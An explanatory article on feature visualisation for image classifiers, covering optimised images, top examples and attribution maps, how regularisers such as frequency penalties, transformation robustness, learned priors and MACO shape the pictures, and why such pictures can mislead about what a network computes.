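# Explaining neural networks with optimised images and visualisations, and how the pictures can mislead

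## What optimised images, example images and heat maps are meant to show

Feature visualisation is a method for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of the network, starts from random noise, and changes the pixels step by step so that the chosen part reacts more and more strongly. The resulting optimised image is a clue to what that part responds to. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique as activation maximisation, and both names are still in use.

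The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the method as the artificial counterpart of this search for a cell's preferred stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another. Researchers studying an artificial network have access to every weight in it, so they can calculate how changing any pixel would alter any neuron's output and use this to construct a preferred stimulus.

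Researchers usually look at an optimised image alongside real images from a dataset and heat maps of particular images. Each kind of picture is evidence about something different, but people can easily interpret one kind as if it were another.

### From pixels to activations

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Each layer is made up of neurons, and the number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), makes the neuron nonlinear.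 Without a nonlinear step, all the layers together could only compute weighted sums of the input numbers, plus constants.

Training an ImageNet classifier means adjusting its weights using roughly 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, until the final layer tends to give the right label the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Most of the networks in the early visualisation work are convolutional. In these networks, a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image or the previous layer's output, applying the same weights at every position. This produces a map of activations, one for each position, called a channel. If a filter's weights match a vertical edge, its channel has high values wherever the image contains one. InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a Google classifier that appears throughout this literature,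 has more than 5,000 channels, according to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features*.

According to the chapter, channels in the first layers respond to edges and simple textures, those in later layers to more complex textures and patterns, and those in the last convolutional layers to objects or their parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces some of these steps through the weights of InceptionV1. One neuron detects cars because its connections make it respond to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

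A unit is whatever part of the network a researcher chooses to study, such as a single neuron, a whole channel or a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons. Their activations for one input are 500 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction is any weighted combination of axes, such as equal parts of neuron 12 and neuron 90. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, and the optimised image for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random directions, many of which seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though less often than single neurons did.

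### Three kinds of picture

The simplest way to study a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate it most. These top examples, often displayed in sets of nine, are real images, so they show what in the data activates the unit under realistic conditions. But objects often appear together in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit reacts to a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused the reaction. The collection may also lack an image that would distinguish the two, and the top nine may belong to only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit.

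An optimised image is instead meant to show what input would activate the unit most, whether or not such an input exists. This can separate the bird from the branch, because adding a branch does not help the optimisation if only the bird raises the activation. Olah and colleagues therefore hold that the method establishes a causal link, since everything in the picture is there to make the unit fire more. They treat top examples as a complement, used to test the unit in practice and to reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimised image missed. This is a good argument about the optimised image itself, but it does not establish how much that image has in common with the photographs on which the network normally works.

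Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are heat maps of how much each part of a single input contributed to an activation or an output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both optimised images and attribution maps. For a class such as "goose", they optimised an image to give the class a high score, without tying it to any particular photograph. For a given photograph, they computed how sensitive the class score was to a small change in each pixel and displayed the size of that sensitivity as a map. The map shows where in the image the evidence lay. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) write in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that attribution deals with the "where" question but often falls short on the "what". For example, heat over a dog's face does not show whether the fur, the eyes or the outline mattered.

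### Gradient ascent on a two-number input

A unit with two inputs, a and b, is enough to show how the optimisation works. Suppose the unit computes 3a + 4b and the input may have length at most 1, meaning that a² + b² must not exceed 1. Without some limit of this kind, one could keep raising the activation forever by making the numbers larger.

The gradient lists how fast the activation rises as each input number rises. For this unit it is (3, 4). Gradient ascent moves the input a small way in that direction, brings it back within the permitted length, and repeats. From (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Shrinking this to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next step gives (0.88, 0.48), with an activation of 4.56. After about a dozen more steps, the input settles at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is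 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

No permitted input gives a higher activation, because a weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights. Multiplying the optimum, (0.6, 0.8), by its activation, 5, therefore gives the exact weights, (3, 4). If a and b were the brightness of two pixels, the optimised image would accurately represent the unit. Erhan and colleagues observed the same of first-layer units, whose best input is proportional to the filter.

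The other two kinds of picture can look quite different for the same unit. Suppose the dataset holds only three inputs, (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.5). Their activations are 3, 3.1 and 2, so the top example is (0.9, 0.1), and a viewer would conclude that the unit responds mainly to a. An attribution map for that example depends on how it is calculated. The sensitivity measure of Simonyan and colleagues gives 3 for a and 4 for b, whatever the input. A common alternative multiplies the sensitivity by the input value, which gives 2.7 for a and 0.4 for b. All these results are correct, but the sensitivities describe the unit's weights, the top example reflects the available data, and the products give each input value's share of one activation.

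For a real network the procedure is the same on a larger scale. The weights stay fixed, and the update rule is

x_new = x + ε · ∂h/∂x

where x is the image, h the activation of the chosen unit, and ε the step size. Researchers can put a single neuron in the place of h, or the sum over a whole channel, or the score of a class. For classes, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score and not the probability, since one way to raise the probability of "goose" is to push down the scores of all the other classes, which teaches the viewer little about geese.

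The guarantee in the two-number example no longer holds once units are nonlinear. The gradient then changes from one image to the next instead of being (3, 4) everywhere, so ascent can end on different peaks from different starting points, and even the highest peak may reveal little about the unit's behaviour elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues expected this problem but did not find it at first. Using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, they ran the ascent from nine random starts for each unit and got roughly the same pattern from most of them. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the ascent no longer converged to a single optimum, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the data were so simple. On large modern classifiers, plain ascent often produces fine-grained noise that has no recognisable content but still activates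 the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a constraint or preference that keeps the image from turning into noise.

### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it isn't detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because its optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Such units make a network hard to follow, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent 25 different relations. A single optimised image of a polysemantic unit can also mislead, since it may show only one of the unit's meanings.

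The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Olah and colleagues found a case that fits, where the signal from the car detector described above spreads in the next layer over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. For language models, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition as a hypothesis and notes that finding polysemantic neurons does not prove it. Single neurons can still be useful to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one class of neurons in language models gives as sparse a description as the main alternative, the sparse autoencoder.

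A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of p activations, e, into a longer list of m numbers, z, and training pushes most of these to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant, e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant. Each direction d is a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers hope that one feature will stand for cat faces and another for car fronts where a single neuron had mixed the two, but the training does not ensure this. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that an autoencoder can meet all the usual technical conditions, including having many nearly perpendicular directions with few active at once, and still yield directions that match no human concept.

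### Readable and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing by Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguishes an interpretation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. The same distinction applies to pictures. A viewer can easily recognise the dog snouts in an image, but cannot tell by studying it more closely whether it accurately reflects what the unit computes.

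Colin and colleagues tested how coherent a unit's top images look to people, using 481 participants. In each trial a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The units were either neurons or directions from a dictionary, which is a set of directions learned from the activations. The dictionary was learned by a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, people chose correctly in 76.2 per cent of trials with neurons and 85.1 per cent with directions. For the older classifier VGG16 the figures were 77.1 and 81.5 per cent. These scores do not show that the network uses the directions, which the team tested separately by estimating how sensitive the output was to each one. The directions mattered about as much as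 the neurons in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

That second test is essential because coherent pictures are weak evidence that a feature influences the model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the point that a vision model feature's top examples may all look alike even when the feature has no established effect on what the model does. Testing for an effect requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the input or an internal activation and seeing what else changes. Another safeguard is a sanity check, a test that a trustworthy method must pass, although passing does not prove it trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary trained autoencoders with versions whose directions stayed close to their random starting values. When the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original activations,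 the near-random versions disturbed the model's output about as little as the ordinary ones, and sometimes less. A good score on that measure is therefore poor evidence that training has found the network's own features.

Molnar warns that feature visualisation can create an "illusion of interpretability", in which a person looks at hundreds of optimised images and feels that they understand the network, but still does not understand how its channels interact. The images do contain information about a unit, and they describe a linear unit completely. But units in real networks are nonlinear, many are polysemantic, and the input that activates a unit most strongly is usually unlike the inputs the network receives in use. This raises the question of when an optimised image shows what the network does on ordinary inputs.

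## The 2017 pictures of InceptionV1 and what the regulariser adds

Plain gradient ascent on a large classifier tends to produce noise, so nearly every recognisable optimised image depends on both the network and a regulariser. The best-known examples come from *Feature Visualization*, in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed every channel of InceptionV1 and published the settings they used. They built on eight years of earlier work, and most of the notable papers from those years introduced a new regulariser as one of their main contributions.

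### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

In 2009 Erhan and colleagues constrained the optimisation very little. After each step they rescaled the image to make its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, match the average for the dataset. They also tried keeping every pixel within the range of the real digits, but this gave worse results. Their images looked more like parts of training examples than whole ones, and they thought these partial images might represent a single unit more accurately.

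Simonyan and colleagues carried the method over to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They searched for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. Because they had subtracted the average training image from the network's inputs, they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end. Every picture they published therefore contains the average training image, whatever the class.

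*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) showed that, without a regulariser, direct ascent on a class probability quickly reached more than 99.99 per cent confidence on images that nobody could recognise. The same procedure gave more recognisable images when the researchers shrank all pixel values slightly at each step, blurred the image a little and set the faintest pixels to zero. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers for the same purpose.

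The technique reached a wide public in June 2015 through a Google blog post, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They started from noise and adjusted it towards what the network classified as a banana. This worked well only when they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They also applied the method to photographs, in the variant that became known as DeepDream. They chose a whole layer and strengthened whatever was already active in it. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each pass made it more bird-like, which strengthened the bird-related activations on the next pass. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornament, and higher layers produced whole objects. Most of these were animals, because most of the training images showed animals. The objects also depended on the starting photograph. Horizons tended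 to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves.

### What to maximise

*Feature Visualization* lists five main objectives. In its notation, layerₙ[x, y, z] is the activation at position (x, y) in channel z of layer n, and a colon in place of an index means every value of that index.

| Target | Quantity to raise | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | layerₙ[x, y, z] | The pattern appears in one place |
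| A channel | layerₙ[:, :, z] | The pattern repeats across the image |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | layerₙ[:, :, :]² | Whatever the starting image activates becomes exaggerated |
| Class score before softmax | pre_softmax[k] | Evidence for the class, which similar classes may share |
| Class probability after softmax | softmax[k] | Evidence for the class, or only evidence against its rivals |

Most of the published pictures use the channel objective. It adds up the channel's activation at every position, so a pattern that raises the total in one place will raise it in others too, and the image fills up with copies. A picture with thirty eyes is therefore not evidence that the channel needs thirty eyes to activate.

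DeepDream's feedback loop comes from the square in its objective. If a is a neuron's activation, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a. A neuron with an activation of 10 therefore contributes ten times as much to the image update as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1, so small initial differences in activation grow.

For classes, the choice between score and probability is less settled than it looks. If a is the score of the chosen class and s its probability, the gradient of the probability is

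∂s/∂x = s · (∂a/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x)

where the sum runs over all classes. The subtracted sum rewards an image for lowering the scores of rival classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score. But there is also a factor of s in front. On a noise image, each of 1,000 classes might have a probability of about 0.001, so the gradient almost vanishes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore suggest that the probability may simply be harder to optimise. Using the logarithm of the probability removes the factor s and keeps the subtraction, so it offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well, while the 2017 team found that a closely related fix was no better than the raw score.

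The two objectives also give different information about a class. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The image shows features the classifier associates with hartebeests, but may leave out those that distinguish them from impalas.

### Where the noise comes from

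High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, like a fine checkerboard. When the 2017 team optimised images for InceptionV1 without a regulariser, these patterns dominated the image even after the team had carefully tuned the step size. If they ran the process long enough, some of what the neuron detects tended to appear, but the noise still covered most of it.

Part of the cause is how software computes gradients. It works backwards through the layers, and at a convolutional layer each output position passes its gradient back to the patch of inputs under its filter. Many layers have a stride of 2, meaning the filter moves two positions at a time. A filter three wide then covers inputs 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Away from the edge, every odd-numbered input belongs to two patches and every even-numbered input to only one. In two dimensions, some inputs belong to four patches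 and others to one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces checkerboard patterns in gradients to this uneven overlap, which gives some pixels several times the gradient of their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the picture.

Pooling layers also contribute. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position that held it. Odena and colleagues suspected that this produces a second, less regular kind of high-frequency noise. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) later measured more high-frequency power in gradients with max pooling than with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly. Pooling cannot be the only source, though, because *DAVE* (2026) has to filter high-frequency artefacts out of heat maps for vision transformers, a newer type of network that normally has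 no max pooling.

The noise is also closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a photograph of a school bus with barely visible changes gets the label "ostrich". The attacker follows the gradient of a class score, as in feature visualisation, but starts from a photograph and stops early. *Feature Visualization* describes the noise as a kind of cheating, because it activates neurons in ways that do not occur in real life.

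*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence against that description. The researchers picked a random class for each training photograph, made tiny changes to the photograph until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might then be labelled "cat". The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on this dataset classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information about cats that also holds for real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, meaning that they help to predict the label but a very small change to the image can reverse them.

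This does not mean that all of the noise is meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher has built adversarial examples that carry no such information, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their conclusion. The noise in an unregularised image is probably a mixture of gradient artefacts and patterns that the network uses on photographs. A regulariser that removes one will tend to remove the other.

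### How the regularisers work

*Frequency penalties* act on the noise directly. One version subtracts the total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, from the quantity to be maximised. Another blurs the image at each step, so that the update rule becomes

x_new = r(x) + ε · ∂h/∂x

where r is the blur. Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Let s be the brightness they share and d the difference between them, and suppose that a unit computes s + 3d. To keep the numbers finite, subtract ½(s² + d²), a penalty like the one Simonyan and colleagues used. The best input is then s = 1, d = 3. The picture consists mainly of contrast between the two pixels, which is an accurate account of this unit. Now subtract a further 4.5d² to encourage smoothness. The best input becomes s = 1, d = 0.3, and the unit's activation falls from 10 to 1.9. Nothing about the unit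 has changed, but the picture is now almost flat.

Real edges are also sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so frequency penalties weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem slightly.

*Transformation robustness* means randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Even one-pixel shifts help. If the gradient pushes a row of pixels towards alternating values, +1, −1, +1, −1, then after a one-pixel shift it pushes the same pixels towards −1, +1, −1, +1, and the two updates cancel. A stripe four pixels wide survives the same shift except at its edges. Odena and colleagues saw checkerboard artefacts shrink when DeepDream applied the network at a different position in each step. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based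 Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally, for heat maps, that taking a gradient amplifies the parts of a network's response that vary rapidly with the input, and that averaging over perturbed inputs damps them.

*Learned priors* replace these rules of thumb with a model of what images look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that uses a generator, a second network trained to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The optimisation changes these numbers, rather than the pixels, until the generator produces an image that activates the chosen unit. The results look far more natural than images optimised pixel by pixel. They also resemble the top examples from the dataset, and it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the generator or from the network under study.

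*Preconditioning* changes the steps that the optimisation takes. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised these strengths instead of the pixels. Broad waves are normally much stronger than fine ones in natural images, so they scaled the strengths to give every frequency equal energy in those images. A step of a given size then changes the broad waves most. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the team measured their correlations in the training set and optimised three uncorrelated combinations of them.

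Preconditioning leaves the peaks of the objective where they are, so the team doubted whether it counts as a regulariser. The two-pixel unit shows why this is hard to decide. Its original objective has a peak at s = 1, d = 3. If each step moves s by a tenth of its gradient and d by only a thousandth of its own, ten steps from zero give s = 0.65 and d = 0.03, which is a smooth picture. After 5,000 steps d has reached 2.98, and the picture is mostly contrast again. Stopping early therefore gives a smooth image even though the objective has no smoothness penalty. In a real network, with many peaks, preconditioning can also change which peak the optimisation reaches. The team found that their images kept improving as they added exponentially more steps, which suggests slow progress towards a distant peak. But they also found that preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they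 turned every regulariser off.

### The published recipe

Unless they noted otherwise, the team made the images in the article with 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. They set the learning rate to 0.05 and worked in the Fourier space with uncorrelated colours. At every step they transformed the image in this order:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
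2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Each setting reflects a judgement about which differences between images should not matter. A unit that responded only to a line at exactly 45 degrees would look less selective with these settings, because the image has to activate the unit across a range of ten degrees.

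*Feature Visualization* places all such methods on a spectrum from weak to strong regularisation. Optimising without a regulariser produces adversarial noise. Frequency penalties, transformation robustness and learned priors are progressively stronger, and at the far end the researcher searches a dataset for real images instead of optimising. Weakly regularised images are relatively free of accidental correlations in the data, but they have little connection with the inputs a network receives in use. Strongly regularised images look realistic but bring the correlations back. A generator trained mostly on photographs of birds on branches may well draw a branch under every bird, which leaves the viewer no better off than with the photographs. Later methods that build real-image statistics into the regulariser have moved further towards the realistic end.

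### Several images for one unit

Researchers need several different images for the same unit to find the kinds of input that a single optimised image misses. Starting from different random images often does not help, because the results converge. Earlier researchers started from varied dataset images instead, with limited success according to *Feature Visualization*. *Feature Visualization* (2017) optimised several images at once and added a diversity term that favours differences between them.

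They borrowed the measure of difference from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image they computed a table G, known as a Gram matrix, from the activations of a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j], summed over all positions (x, y)

An entry is large when channels i and j are strongly active in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so moving an object to another corner of the image hardly alters the table. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

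C = − Σₐ Σ_b≠ₐ vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here vec flattens a table into one long list of numbers. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Four images make twelve ordered pairs, so C is −12 when the images are identical and rises towards 0 as they diverge. The optimisation maximises C together with the activations.

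An ordinary optimised image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. The team concluded that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

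For the polysemantic unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the same method produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. The article calls this a strange mixture of ideas and suggests that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. The later *Zoom In* mentions the cars but not the foxes, so even a careful reader's list of a unit's meanings depends partly on how they interpret the pictures.

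According to the article, the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, because it pushes the images to differ. If an image without eyes activates unit 143 strongly, then the unit does not need eyes to activate strongly. But eyes in one of several diverse images do not show that the unit responds to them, since the diversity term may have put them there. The differences between the images can also be unnatural. For a unit that responds to balls, the term produced varied balls but did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

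### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation, and uses four units from layer mixed4a as examples. The photographs that activated these units most suggested that they detect baseballs, animal faces, clouds and buildings, while the optimised images suggested stripes, snouts, fluffiness and sky. These corrections are plausible, but the article supports them only by setting pictures side by side. A direct test would compare the first unit's activation on stripes without a baseball and on a baseball without stripes.

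When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the class "dumbbell" in *Inceptionism*, the results included a weightlifter's muscular arm. An arm is only a correlate of a dumbbell, but it may well raise the network's dumbbell score if, as the team guessed, the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without one. The arm is therefore not a clear counterexample to the claim, which concerns the causes of the network's output. The team's regulariser favoured properties such as correlation between neighbouring pixels, and it is hard to see how that alone could produce an arm. With a learned prior, the same picture would be weaker evidence that arms raise the score, because a generator can learn from photographs that arms and dumbbells go together.

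Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which researchers tested what optimised images suggested about a captioning network. The researchers optimised images to make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no bird. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and edited the bird out. The network still reported a bird. The optimised images had pointed to a real fault, but only the edited photograph established that the branch was enough to cause the caption.

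Optimisation can reveal that a network relies on something a person would consider incidental, so the claim holds in a limited form. But the regulariser and the diversity term add details, so not everything in the picture necessarily raises the activation. The regulariser also filters out some of what does raise it. In practice, viewers seem to gain little causal knowledge. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) found that viewers correctly predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph 68 per cent of the time with such images, against 60 per cent without them.

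### What the regulariser puts into the picture

The first pitfall is to credit the network with something that the regulariser contributed. For example, images optimised pixel by pixel for the bell pepper class often show pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. The network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or changing pixels one by one may make it easier to add another fragment than to assemble a whole pepper. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) dealt with scattered fragments by confining part of the optimisation to the centre of the image, which often produced a single, centred object. Whether the image shows one pepper or many then depends on the researcher's settings, and neither picture establishes whether the network has learned the shape of a whole pepper.

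Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it"* that regularisation is already an interpretation, made before the viewer looks. He discusses images that Gabriel Goh produced from a Yahoo pornography classifier using a learned generator. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought the negative examples in the training data were the likely reason. The generator may also simply have been good at landscapes, and the images alone cannot rule this out. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one. That helps when a unit has several meanings, but a bias in the regulariser would affect all of the images.

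Some evidence suggests that a strong prior does not hide everything a network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The images optimised for it showed the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned from photographs with normal ones. The generator could also produce blurred and cut-up images when the network responded to them. This check is useful because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, but it covers only a few obvious properties of an image. A subtler error, such as an extra branch or a missing texture, could still go unnoticed.

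It is harder to notice what the regulariser removes than what it adds. Ilyas and colleagues list the 2017 method among approaches that hide predictive features that the network uses. If they are right, a cleaner picture may be less faithful, and no regulariser can solve the problem for a network that relies on patterns people cannot see. They conclude that the training would have to change.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, and at each step altered the training images slightly in the way that would most increase the network's error. This discourages a network from relying on non-robust features. They then optimised images to maximise the activation of individual units in the layer before the output, without a regulariser. The images showed recognisable features.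 Each unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that most activated the unit also contained that feature. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the same procedure gave images that looked meaningless or hardly differed from the starting image. Adding random shifts and rotations improved the pictures for VGG16, another ordinarily trained network, but they remained much harder to recognise than those from the adversarially trained network.

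Engstrom and colleagues say that their images are based entirely on the model, with no added bias. This is true of the optimisation, but their training method introduces a preference for patterns people can see. It also produces a different network, usually with slightly lower accuracy, whose pictures cannot replace those of a network already trained in the ordinary way, such as InceptionV1.

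## Newer methods that push optimised images towards real photographs

The 2017 recipe worked well on the networks of its time, but on later classifiers, such as large ResNets and vision transformers, it tends to produce fine noise or one fragment copied across the frame. Most of its successors bring the images closer to real photographs. Their standard of realism may come from average image statistics, a set of reference photographs or a generator. The more realistic the images are, the harder it is to tell how much of each one came from the network.

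### Why the older recipe fails on larger networks

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured the noise directly. They used the 2017 method to optimise images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, then compared the average strength of each spatial frequency in these images with that in ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had far more energy in the high frequencies. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

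Fel and colleagues suspect that the 2017 frequency scaling, which favours broad waves, stops working when a network is very deep. The scaling only slows the growth of fine patterns, so they can still build up over many steps. The usual remedy was to add more random transformations. About a dozen were enough for VGG, but Fel and colleagues report that no number of transformations makes the method work on modern architectures.

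Repetition has a different cause. Many classifiers average each channel over the whole image before computing the class scores, so if one dog's snout raises a score, a second will often raise it further. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that a repeated pattern produces unusually many high activations in one channel. An objective that only rewards activation doesn't discourage this.

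The older method is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoder features, with penalties on total variation and large pixel values, and with padding, shifting, scaling and rotation of the image.

### MACO: fixed strengths and free positions

Fel and colleagues call their method MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so the phases carry much of the information about shapes. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

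MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. The optimisation cannot change how much energy each frequency has, so the image cannot accumulate excess high-frequency energy. Keeping these energies fixed also halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune a penalty. Each step needs only two random changes, a little added noise and a crop covering about a quarter of the image on average.

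The two-pixel unit from the previous section shows what information the constraint can hide. The unit computes s + 3d, where s is the brightness the pixels share and d is the difference between them. Suppose the constraint fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs, 1 for s and 0.1 for d. Only the signs can then vary, and the best input is s = 1, d = 0.1. A unit that computes 3s + d has the same best input, although it gives much less weight to contrast. The picture therefore shows the direction of the contrast but not how heavily the unit weighs it. Real images have many more waves and continuous phases, so their pictures contain far more information, but they too cannot show a preference for an unusual amount of fine detail.

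Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers recognised the intended class in each image. For images optimised on a ResNet, VGG16 did so 90 per cent of the time with MACO and 20 per cent with the 2017 method. For images optimised on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the figures were 64 and 30 per cent. The gain was much smaller on FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. For the ResNet, FID fell only from 318 to 313.

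They also found a trade-off between realism and activation. On FlexiViT, the complete method gave an average class score of 5.1. Removing a transparency mask, the cropping and the noise, one after another, raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs.

In a study with 174 people, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose which would activate a class unit more. Participants given MACO images did significantly better than those given images from the 2017 method, who did not differ significantly from people given no images. This is good evidence that MACO images contain usable information about class outputs, but the study did not include units inside the network.

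### VITAL: matching activations instead of maximising them

According to Görgün and colleagues, MACO's pictures are still highly repetitive on networks such as ResNet50 and ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer. Their method, VITAL, optimises an image to match the distribution of activations that a set of reference images produces in several layers, instead of maximising activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 small crops of training images that activate it most, each from a different image.

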